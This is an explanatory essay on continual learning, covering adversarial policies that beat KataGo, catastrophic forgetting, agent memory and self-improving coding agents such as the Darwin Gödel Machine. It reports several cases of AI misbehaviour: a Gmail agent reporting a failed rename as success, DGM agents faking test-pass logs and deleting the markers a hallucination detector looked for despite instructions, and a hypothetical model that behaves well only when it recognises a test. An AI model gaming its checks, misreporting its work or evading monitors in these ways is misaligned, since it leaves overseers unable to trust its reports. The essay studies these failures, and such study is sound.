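KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, also learned by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in a trained copy with frozen weights. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat that copy. The adversary could see how KataGo's network responded to any position but could not see or change its weights.

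The adversary first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked it with a simple rule about passing and trained the adversary again. This time it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

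The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search helped less than one might expect, given that search had raised AlphaGo Zero from 3,055 to 5,185 on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

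The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary loses to amateurs who would lose to any professional. These results cannot all fit on a single scale of ability, even within one game.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied records of the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, citing the Financial Times, put his record at 14 wins in 15 games.

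Pelrine had learned from a set of game records, while KataGo was frozen and did not learn from losing to him. But Go players had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the weakness. Another learning program found it, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Self-play may explain how such a large gap survived 15,000 processor-days of training. Both sides use the same network, so if it misjudges an endangered ring as safe, neither side will attack the ring, and the mistake will not show up in the game results.

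### What retraining repaired

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games with a slightly different ring of stones.

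*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, which by then used more of these starting positions. A new adversary beat the strongest network of December 2023 in 91 per cent of games, this time by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. The developers added the new positions to the training, but another adversary, using a larger ring, won 56 per cent of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched deeply.

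For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, won 81 per cent of games against it when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. The new adversary won only 4 per cent when KataGo searched eight times as much, so the training had helped. But the adversary from the final round still won 42 per cent of games at a much deeper search setting.

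The third defence was a different type of network. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer had suggested two causes for the weakness. The first was that KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, which encourages shortcuts that fail on large rings. The second was that such rings are rare in practice games. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of network that does not build up information from neighbouring points in this way. The program lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary that used rings. This is evidence against the first cause but not the second, and Tseng and colleagues themselves suspect self-play.

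Retraining fixes a particular mistake and takes little work compared with finding it, but the retrained programs did not learn the general lesson. The various rings look much alike to a person, and Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to teach a novice to defend against them. Yet a program that had practised against one kind of ring kept losing to others. For future work, they propose, among other remedies, a program that updates itself while its opponents are still searching for a weakness, so that it would no longer stay fixed while in use.

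## Why deployed language models stop learning

KataGo kept losing to the same trick because the copy that people played against had frozen weights. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also freeze their language models before customers use them. Premise 1 comes closest to being true in this case.

Training could continue after release, but developers choose to stop it. They have several reasons, and the hardest to eliminate is catastrophic forgetting.

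### Why developers freeze a model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and then release it. User feedback may go into the next version, but developers train and test that version separately. Since the weights don't change after the test, customers get the same model the testers examined.

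The article then describes a hypothetical assistant for programmers, CodeBot, that updates its weights whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malicious software. Some users object, saying they are security professionals who need the code for their work, and many are telling the truth. CodeBot learns to treat objections as usually justified, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. After six months, the test results no longer match its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it.

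A model that keeps learning after release could stop refusing harmful requests, because its training to refuse them is stored in the same weights as everything else, and later learning can overwrite it. More frequent tests would help only partly, since a model that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests, and might come to behave well only when it recognises one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift before it needs a new test, logging its updates, and confining new learning to one part of the network. Nobody has fully developed any of these methods. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference talk, points out that many methods for making models behave as intended also assume a single model that stays the same.

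Users might also corrupt a model on purpose. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it in 2016, after people on Twitter got it to post racist messages, although some had only told it to repeat their words. Developers can easily delete a false entry from a file of notes, but they have no reliable way to remove one bad habit from a network's weights. They could restore an older copy of the model, but they would lose everything useful it had learned since.

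Cost is another reason. Training takes more calculation than answering, because the computer also has to work out how to change each weight. According to Inc. Russia, updating a language model can cost millions of dollars. Customers also normally share one set of weights, so a company whose model learned separately from each customer would have to store something different for each one.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes further training cheaper by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Transformer compares the file size of one such set to that of a short phone video. The method works well for small adjustments but not for large new skills. Still, cost alone probably wouldn't keep every model frozen. Developers would have more reason to pay for further training if it didn't damage what the model had already learned.

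### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting happens. Suppose it calculates

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and starts with both weights at 0. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Both inputs are equal, so training raises both weights equally until they reach (1, 1), and the model answers 1 + 1 = 2.

In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, but the model currently outputs 1. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input. The second input is 0, so only w₁ changes, rising from 1 to 3, and the model now gets B right. But on task A it now outputs 3 + 1 = 4.

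The model had enough capacity for both tasks. With weights of (3, −1), it would answer 3 − 1 = 2 on A and 3 on B. But training on B did nothing to lower w₂.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen identified this problem in 1989 and named it catastrophic interference. They taught a small network to add one to a number and then taught it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it forgot the first, whereas a child who learns 2 + 3 doesn't forget 1 + 3. The brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories separately and replaying them gradually.

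Replay works for the two-weight model too. The table below alternates between the tasks. At each step, training corrects the whole error and divides the correction equally between the weights whose input is 1. (Real training takes many smaller steps.)

| Latest training | w₁ | w₂ | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Task B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
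| Task A again | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Task B again | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Task A again | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Task B again | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

After each round of B, the error on A is half what it was before: 2, then 1, then 0.5. If the rounds continue, the weights approach (3, −1). AlphaGo Zero's training similarly mixed older games with new ones.

### Protecting the weights that matter

Replay needs the old examples, which a developer may have deleted or may have no right to keep. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed an alternative, elastic weight consolidation, which only needs the old weights and a record of how important each one was. While the network learns task B, training minimises

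L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on task B, and wᵢ* is the value weight i had after task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's answers on A depend on that weight. The second part of the formula pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, with a stronger pull on the more important weights. λ sets the overall strength of the pull.

In the example, the two weights affect the answer on A equally, so F₁ and F₂ are both 1. If we measure the error on B by its square, training minimises

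(w₁ − 3)² + (λ/2)[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]

The minimum is at w₂ = 1 and w₁ = (6 + λ)/(2 + λ). If λ is 2, the weights settle at (2, 1), and the model outputs 3 on A and 2 on B, so it is wrong by 1 on both. Weaker springs (smaller λ) reduce the error on B and increase it on A, and stiffer springs do the opposite. The two errors add up to 2 for any λ.

The method fails here because it treats each weight separately. Raising w₁ by 2 does not harm A if w₂ falls by 2, but the formula penalises both changes. A penalty that recorded how the weights affect A in combination would let training reach (3, −1). But it would need an entry for every pair of weights, and a network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Elastic weight consolidation can do better in a large network if the old task hardly uses some of the weights, because those weights can then change freely.

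Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports that penalties of this kind tend to fail when a network has to learn new categories one after another and then tell them all apart. Few methods do better than replay in such tests. Replay also works on language models with up to 10 billion weights. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited in the article, continued training on new text while mixing in a small fraction of the old text and adjusting the size of the training steps. Their models did as well as models retrained on all the old and new text together.

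Transformer therefore overstates the problem when it says that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned. A developer who has kept the old data can update a model at much lower cost. But engineers have to choose which old data to replay and how much, and they do this before release. If a model learned from its users, the model or someone else would have to make those choices while it was in use.

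### Networks that become worse at learning

Networks that train for a long time can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, they gave networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. They scored the networks only on the current task, so forgetting earlier ones did not lower the score. With standard training methods, the networks still became worse at learning new tasks, and eventually learned no better than a much simpler network with few layers.

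Such a network has the same capacity as before, but ordinary training can no longer make good use of it. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with a method they called continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the ideas behind this method also make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has a commercial interest in being right, because he and Javed founded Oak Lab to build machines that keep learning. The 2024 experiments did not test the method on large language models.

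### Twenty facts, one at a time

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (July 2026) directly tested forgetting in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3-4B, a free model with about four billion weights, 20 invented facts one after another. A typical one was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small set of extra weights with LoRA and merged it into the model before going on to the next. They did not replay earlier facts.

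They compared two ways of teaching. In one, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They then asked new questions. Some required the model only to state a fact, while others required it to use one, for example to work out whether a zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict marking, an answer counted only if it gave the exact conclusion asked for.

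After learning the twentieth fact, the model that had learned by repetition correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the first 19. With varied examples, it correctly answered 46 per cent, spread across most of the facts. Over three runs, which covered 57 earlier facts in total, the model failed every question about 54 of the facts it had learned by repetition, but only three of those it had learned from varied examples.

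The model did much better when it could read the fact in its prompt. On questions that required using a fact, the model trained on varied examples got about 46 per cent right from its weights alone. When O'Neill and colleagues put the same facts back in the prompt, it got 77 per cent right. Before any of this training, the model got 91 per cent right with the fact in its prompt and 4 per cent without it, though these answers were marked more leniently.

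Learning the facts also damaged the model's other abilities. After it learned the 20 short facts from varied examples, its average score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81 to 62 per cent. The questions tested mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow formatting instructions.

A further experiment tested whether forgetting depends on how the model learns a fact or on how it learns later ones. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the later facts as repeated statements, the model correctly answered only 8 or 9 per cent of questions about the original fact. When they used varied examples, it correctly answered 44 to 48 per cent. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference. If several users taught the same model, it could therefore forget what one user had taught it through varied examples after another user taught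 it something else through repeated statements.

The lost facts may still have been in the model in some form. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it usually gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning the fact. About two-thirds of its wrong answers to those questions contained material from facts it had learned later. The model may have been retrieving the wrong fact, though O'Neill and colleagues don't show that anyone could recover the right one. They also tried pushing each update to use different directions in the network from earlier updates. The score on questions that required using a fact rose only from 44.4 to 46.7 per cent, too little to establish a benefit.

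Larger models might forget less, and facts consistent with what a model has already learned might be easier to add than invented facts that contradict it. Repetition changed the weights more than the varied examples did, which may partly explain its poor result. Even so, varied material seems to help. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which one language model writes news articles and questions about invented events, and another is trained on them. A version of Meta's Llama model trained this way answered 74 per cent of questions about the events correctly, compared with 63 per cent for one of the best alternative methods. But updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as wind speeds in a hurricane, and an ordinary database search did better on those.

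### Learning that engineers do for the machine

Even if researchers prevented forgetting, someone or something would still have to decide what a model should learn and when. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that engineers now make all these decisions. Engineers collect and clean the data, choose the training methods, measure the results, and repeat the work if the world changes. Once in use, the model learns "essentially *nothing*". A toddler with a new toy may press its buttons at random, copy another child or listen to a parent, and switches between these ways of learning without an engineer deciding when.

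Dupoux and colleagues identify three obstacles. Researchers mostly study learning from observation and learning from action separately. People have to coordinate the two by hand. Nobody knows how to build a large system that coordinates them itself.

Their proposed design has a part for each job. System A learns by observing and predicts what will happen next. System B learns by acting and finding out what works. System M controls the other two, using signals such as their uncertainty or prediction errors. Suppose a household robot meets an unfamiliar door handle. System A predicts that pushing will open the door, System B pushes, and the door stays shut. System M could respond to the failed prediction by having B try other movements and A learn from the results. It could also store the episode and replay it later while the robot charges.

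To build such a system, Dupoux and colleagues would imitate evolution. A set of numbers φ, which plays the part of a genetic code, determines how all three systems start:

(A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

During the machine's life, A and B keep changing as it deals with its environment, while M stays the same:

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

At the end of each life, the developers score how well the machine did, and an outer process adjusts φ to produce better learners. Each life produces only one score, so the process might need millions of simulated lives, each involving a lot of learning. The simulations would have to be realistic and run much faster than real time.

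The paper offers a blueprint and no experiment, and it describes fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks as "probably decades away". Its diagnosis is more convincing than its remedy, because a reader can agree that engineers do the model's learning for it and still doubt that a machine needs an imitation of evolution to learn for itself. The contrast with people also has limits, since people don't always direct their own learning. Violinists improve fastest when a teacher chooses their exercises, although even a small child has more say than a language model over what to pay attention to and whom to believe.

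The blueprint is also relevant to premise 1. System M never changes during the machine's life, and it lets the rest keep learning, much like the basic rules of Turing's learning machine.

Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that the more freely a system explores as it learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it will keep to its intended goals. They suggest that people may need to be able to inspect System M and restrict what it does.

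### The forecast for 2026

Other researchers expect a solution much sooner. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the No Priors podcast that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to general machine intelligence, according to Transformer.

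Part of the disagreement is about whether the weights need to change at all. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the case that they don't. If new employees need six months to become useful, a model with a large enough context might keep six months of experience in that context. Some models can already take in one or two million tokens (fragments of words), and two million is about 25 novels, according to Transformer.

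Sutton disagrees, arguing in the interview with Sequoia Capital that the world is far too large and complicated for any training data or simulation to cover, so a system has to keep adjusting to its own surroundings. His interviewer objects that some self-driving cars learned mostly in simulation. Javed replies that engineers had to correct the simulation whenever it failed to match real roads, so people were still doing some of the learning.

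Sutton's argument is a good reason to think that a useful machine must adapt after release, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change, because a model can also adapt by reading about its surroundings in its context. The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues supports using the context for a handful of facts. It provides little evidence about skills that take months of practice, which may be hard to write down at all.

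Google has tried to build models in which some weights keep changing. In its Titans design, a small memory network updates when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Its later Nested Learning approach gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that it was enough.

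By early December 2026, Douglas's forecast looked likely to fail. On 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the models businesses use still don't learn continuously and need repeated guidance, like new employees. The article is about a start-up that sells a remedy, so the company has a reason to stress the problem. But Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* also describes developers as achieving continual learning entirely through scaffolds and text files. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers announced in November that a model had edited its own weights, but each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build up. No leading developer appears to have announced a general solution.

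It is hard to say exactly what would have fulfilled the forecast, because "satisfying" has no agreed test. Someone who cares only whether an assistant does better work in its sixth month than in its first might be satisfied with a model that keeps good notes, even if its weights never change.

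## Agents that change their notes and code but not the model

A frozen model can be part of a system that improves, like the shop's model with its file of corrections. Many companies run language models as agents, using a scaffold that lets the model work towards a goal over many steps, such as by clicking through a website or editing files. Some agents write their own notes for later tasks, and others can rewrite the scaffold's code. One such agent raised its score on a programming test from 20 to 50 per cent. Researchers disagree about how much these changes can improve an agent, because some skills may be impossible to write down.

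### Learning from examples in the context

A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. Suppose a shop gives every product a code, and the owner pastes three of the codes into a conversation: BM-L for a large blue mug, RB-S for a small red bowl and BP-S for a small blue plate. If the owner then asks for the code of a large red plate, the model will probably answer RP-L, although nobody trained it on this shop's system. Its weights hold a general ability to continue patterns, and the three examples determine which pattern it continues. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it became widely known in 2020, when OpenAI described it in GPT-3.

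These examples disappear with the rest of the context when the conversation ends. A model also retains nothing from spending extra time on a hard question, perhaps by trying twenty solutions and choosing the best. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) therefore counts learning during use as continual only if the system saves something that affects its later behaviour. The shop's correction file meets that condition.

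### Memory that outlasts a session

The simplest memory is a text file like the shop's. Programmers keep such files to tell coding agents which tests to run or where to find the documentation. ChatGPT and Claude also save facts about their users between conversations.

When the notes no longer fit in the context, the scaffold has to choose which ones to load. A common method, retrieval, converts each note into a list of numbers, so that notes about similar things get similar numbers. The scaffold converts the new task in the same way and loads the notes whose numbers are closest. Retrieval can miss a useful note if its subject looks unrelated to the task. For example, a customer's question about a late teapot may not bring up the note that the pottery closes in August.

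An agent can also save a skill as working code. If it has written a program that turns the shop's sales records into a monthly chart, it can run the program next month instead of working out the method again. Saved code does the same thing every time, whereas a model may follow a written note incorrectly or not at all.

An invented example, modelled on tests in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), shows how a note can improve an agent's work. The paper gave agents chains of tasks in a test version of Gmail. In the example, an agent has to create a label called "Bills", rename it "Invoices" and attach it to an email from a supplier. It creates the label and types the new name, but moves on without pressing Save. When it can't find a label called "Invoices", it creates a new label with that name, attaches it to the email and reports success. A checking program finds that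 "Bills" is still in the mailbox and marks the renaming as failed.

The scaffold sends the model the record of the attempt and the failed check, with a prompt to explain what went wrong. The model writes a note: "After renaming a label, press Save and check that the new name appears in the list." The scaffold puts this note in the context for the second attempt. The agent presses Save, finds the new name in the list and attaches the label, and all three steps pass.

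If someone deletes the note, the agent will probably repeat its mistake. The note might also help it rename a group of contacts, if that screen has a Save button too. But in a program that saves changes automatically, the agent could waste time looking for a button that doesn't exist. The agent also depended on the checking program to detect the failure, since it had reported its failed attempt as a success.

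### Methods that revise the instructions

Two methods from 2025, GEPA and ACE, turn this process into a routine. GEPA, by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues, revises a single set of instructions. The model attempts some tasks, reads the records of its attempts, and rewrites the instructions to correct the failures. The scaffold then tests the new version on a small set of questions with known answers. The versions that score best become the starting point for the next round.

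ACE (agentic context engineering), by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, keeps a "playbook" of separate notes. A model that repeatedly rewrites its notes as a whole tends to shorten them until useful details disappear, so ACE adds, keeps or drops one note at a time. In the Gmail tests, the model reviewed the playbook after every chain of tasks and marked each note as helpful, harmful or neutral. After every five chains, it added new notes, up to a limit of 50,000 tokens.

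Both methods need a way to tell good results from bad ones. GEPA also evaluates new instructions only on the current task's questions, so it can discard advice that was needed for an earlier task.

### Eight methods in a changing world

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares GEPA and ACE with six methods that change weights or compress the context. It distinguishes between what the researchers call change in space, when a model meets a new domain, such as biology after finance, and change in time, when the task stays the same but the facts change.

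For new domains, the researchers trained the model on using software tools, then on answering questions about company finances, then on biology, with 500 examples of each. For changing facts, they compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and taught the model three batches of 500 facts that had changed. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. For slow trends, they had the model read American companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days.

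The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a free model with about eight billion weights. Scores for facts run from 0 to 1 and are roughly the share of correct answers.

| Method | How it adapts | New domains | Changing facts | Company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the instructions | Finance rose by almost 40 per cent, then fell nearly to where it began | Best scores on changed facts (0.18 on the first batch, 0.24 on the last), but unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse on future years |
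| ACE | Edits a playbook | Similar, but slightly steadier | Similar, but with smaller changes | Better on past years, failed on future ones |
| SFT | Trains on correct answers | At least one domain ended below its starting score | Learned nothing in a cleaner version of the test | Close to guessing |
| SDFT | Trains while staying close to its previous version | All three domains ended at or above their starting scores | Unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15 | Past years about 50 per cent, future years up to 62 |
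| SDPO | Trains on its own better and worse answers | Finance and biology improved, tool use ended near 55–60 per cent | Unchanged facts fell, but by less than with SDFT | Kept its accuracy on future years |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning on groups of answers | At least one domain ended below its starting score | 1.6 points above the untrained model on average, 6.2 at best | Got worse on past and future years |
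| Cartridges | Trains a compact substitute for a long text | Flat or worse | 0.8 points below the untrained model on average | 55–58 per cent |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them | Flat or worse | Within a few points of the untrained model | 46.9 per cent on average |

GEPA learned quickly and then forgot, much as a network does in catastrophic forgetting. But forgetting is easier to avoid with text than with weights. The test carried one set of instructions from each domain to the next without checking it against the earlier domains. A scaffold could instead keep the finance and biology instructions in separate files and load whichever the question requires. It would then have to choose the right file, which is easy for finance and biology but harder when tasks overlap.

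The researchers conclude that online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own fresh attempts, adapts best to changed facts. GEPA scored higher on those facts but lost some of the unchanged ones, while GRPO improved without that loss. But GRPO's average gain was small, and many of the Wikipedia edits had only changed the formatting or the order of a list, so the researchers made a cleaner version of the test, with only real changes and partial credit for nearly correct answers. In that version, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts and SDPO hardly did. Only GRPO and SDPO clearly learned changed facts, both reaching about 0.22 on the last batch, where SDPO had started at 0.17. The cleaner test supports the conclusion about reinforcement learning but weakens the claim that SDFT and SDPO damage unchanged facts.

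The results on company reports are less certain because share prices are hard to predict and each year's test had only 50 reports. A score of 62 per cent means 31 correct predictions, while guessing would give about 25. GRPO probably did badly because a lucky guess earned the same reward as a well-reasoned prediction.

ACE did better in the Gmail tests, where the agent's own actions changed the mailbox. With a playbook, a model with 32 billion weights completed 46.5 per cent of three-step chains, up from 32.4 per cent without one. The playbook helped at every chain length, although the success rate was close to zero for ten-step chains. The experiment had no separate test tasks, so part of the gain may come from notes about those particular chains.

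### From proof to trial and error

An agent's code matters as much as its notes, because the code controls which tools the model has, what input it receives and how often it tries again. An agent that can write programs can therefore try to improve itself by rewriting its own code.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal version in 2003, the Gödel machine, which takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel. It is a program with a goal, expressed as a quantity called utility, that searches for better versions of itself. It may replace its current code with new code only after proving that

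expected utility with the new code > expected utility with the current code.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that a Gödel machine can replace even the part of itself that searches for proofs, if it can prove that the change would help. It would therefore never make a change that was harmful under its own assumptions. But these proofs are hard to find. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a language model a tool for running tests, might help one model and confuse another, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which it will do.

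Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with experiment. Their system, known as the DGM, starts with a single coding agent that runs on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent can run commands and view or overwrite whole files, and has no other tools. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Those with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
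2. The model reads the records of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a larger set.
5. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

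Samuel's checkers program and AlphaGo Zero also tested new versions of themselves, but they changed numbers in a scoring formula or a network. The DGM changes the program around the network. Its archive also lets it return to an old design after a bad change. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents. By contrast, a similar system called SICA always uses its best agent to make the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

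After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent for the original. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real faults in open-source software. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had picked the winner using those same 50 tasks, which favours agents that got lucky on them. On the full set, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a smaller but still large improvement.

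The DGM made practical discoveries during a run of about two weeks. One early change let the agent replace a particular piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task, used a model to pick the best, and kept a record of what had already failed. Human programmers had already used similar techniques. The DGM's best agent performed about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, but worse than the best commercial agents.

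These changes also helped on tasks that were not used to select them. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that developed on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent compared with the original's 20.0 per cent.

The improved code also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved only 19.0 per cent. The original agent did no better with this model than with the older one, because its code could not make use of whatever the new model did better.

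To see whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It progressed at first but soon levelled off, so the improved agents seemed to be better at making further improvements, which is recursive self-improvement in a limited form. A version that always built on the latest agent, without an archive, also did worse than the full DGM. People still chose the tests, the model and the rules for selecting parents, and the DGM could not change any of them.

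### How the agent cheated its own checks

Because the DGM relies on tests, it can accept a change that raises the score without improving the work. Schmidhuber's machine was meant to rule this out.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, the Japanese company that co-developed the system, describes an agent that should have run some software tests. Instead, its model wrote text that looked like a record of every test passing. That text became part of the model's context, and the model went on as if its code had passed. A false record can mislead an agent for as long as it stays in the context, and an agent that saves such records as notes could carry the error into later tasks.

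Zhang and colleagues then used the DGM to try to eliminate these false records. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the log. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have been imitating a tool instead of using one. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this.

One agent scored 1.67 through genuine improvements. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, by removing the markers the detector looked for from its code, despite instructions not to. The model could still invent test results, but the detector could no longer find them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see that code.

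They caught it because the archive keeps every change for people to read. A larger system might make more changes than anyone has time to check.

### An editable method of improvement

The DGM decides what to change next by a fixed procedure, which its designers wrote for programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites both parts. This brought no clear advantage on Polyglot, where the score on the full set rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the original DGM's.

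The difference appeared outside programming. In one test, the agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The typical hyperagent run ended up 71 per cent accurate on new papers, compared with 63 per cent for a reviewing agent designed by people and 0 for the unmodified DGM. The hyperagent had also started at 0, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right format. When the researchers adapted the DGM to the task by hand, it reached 59 per cent. With only five runs of each, they could not rule out that the gap between this version and the hyperagent was due to chance.

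In another test, agents wrote the reward formula for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on making it walk forward, and were then tested on making it raise its body as high as possible, which requires a different movement. The hyperagents almost always produced formulas that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted DGM often produced ones that only taught it to stand tall.

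Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. They took the code-rewriting part of hyperagents that had been run on paper review and robotics, and used it to develop an agent for marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. It produced much better agents within 50 attempts, while the original version produced almost no improvement. Its useful additions included a lasting memory and a way of tracking which changes had worked, so it had in effect developed its own system of notes.

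Other successors mostly change how the search works. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform, and Group-Evolving Agents combine features from different branches. Some later systems also have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that solved 78.3 per cent of 60 tasks selected from SWE-bench. It used a different model from the DGM, so we can't tell from the scores which method of self-improvement is better.

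Hyperagents still used frozen models and fixed tests that people had chosen. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that improvement would speed up or continue without limit.

### Can notes replace practice?

Some people think notes and code will be enough for agents to keep learning, a view known as "prosaic continual learning" because it requires no breakthrough. After each task, the agent would write a few short notes to load every time and longer documents to look up when needed. When the developer released a better model, the new model would take over the notes, correct them and shorten them. The agent would learn more about its workplace from day to day and gain general ability with each new model.

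If an agent reserved half of a million-token context for notes and added 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) each working day, the space would fill in 250 working days. People can keep only a few chunks of information in mind at once, so they have to store experience in long-term memory. A model with this much room may have less need to. Notes are also easier to correct than weights.

The main objection is that practised skill can't be written down. A beginner who memorised a violinist's book of advice about bowing would still be unable to play. A chess master recognises familiar patterns without consulting a list. Reading may help a model combine abilities it already has, while training may give it new ones.

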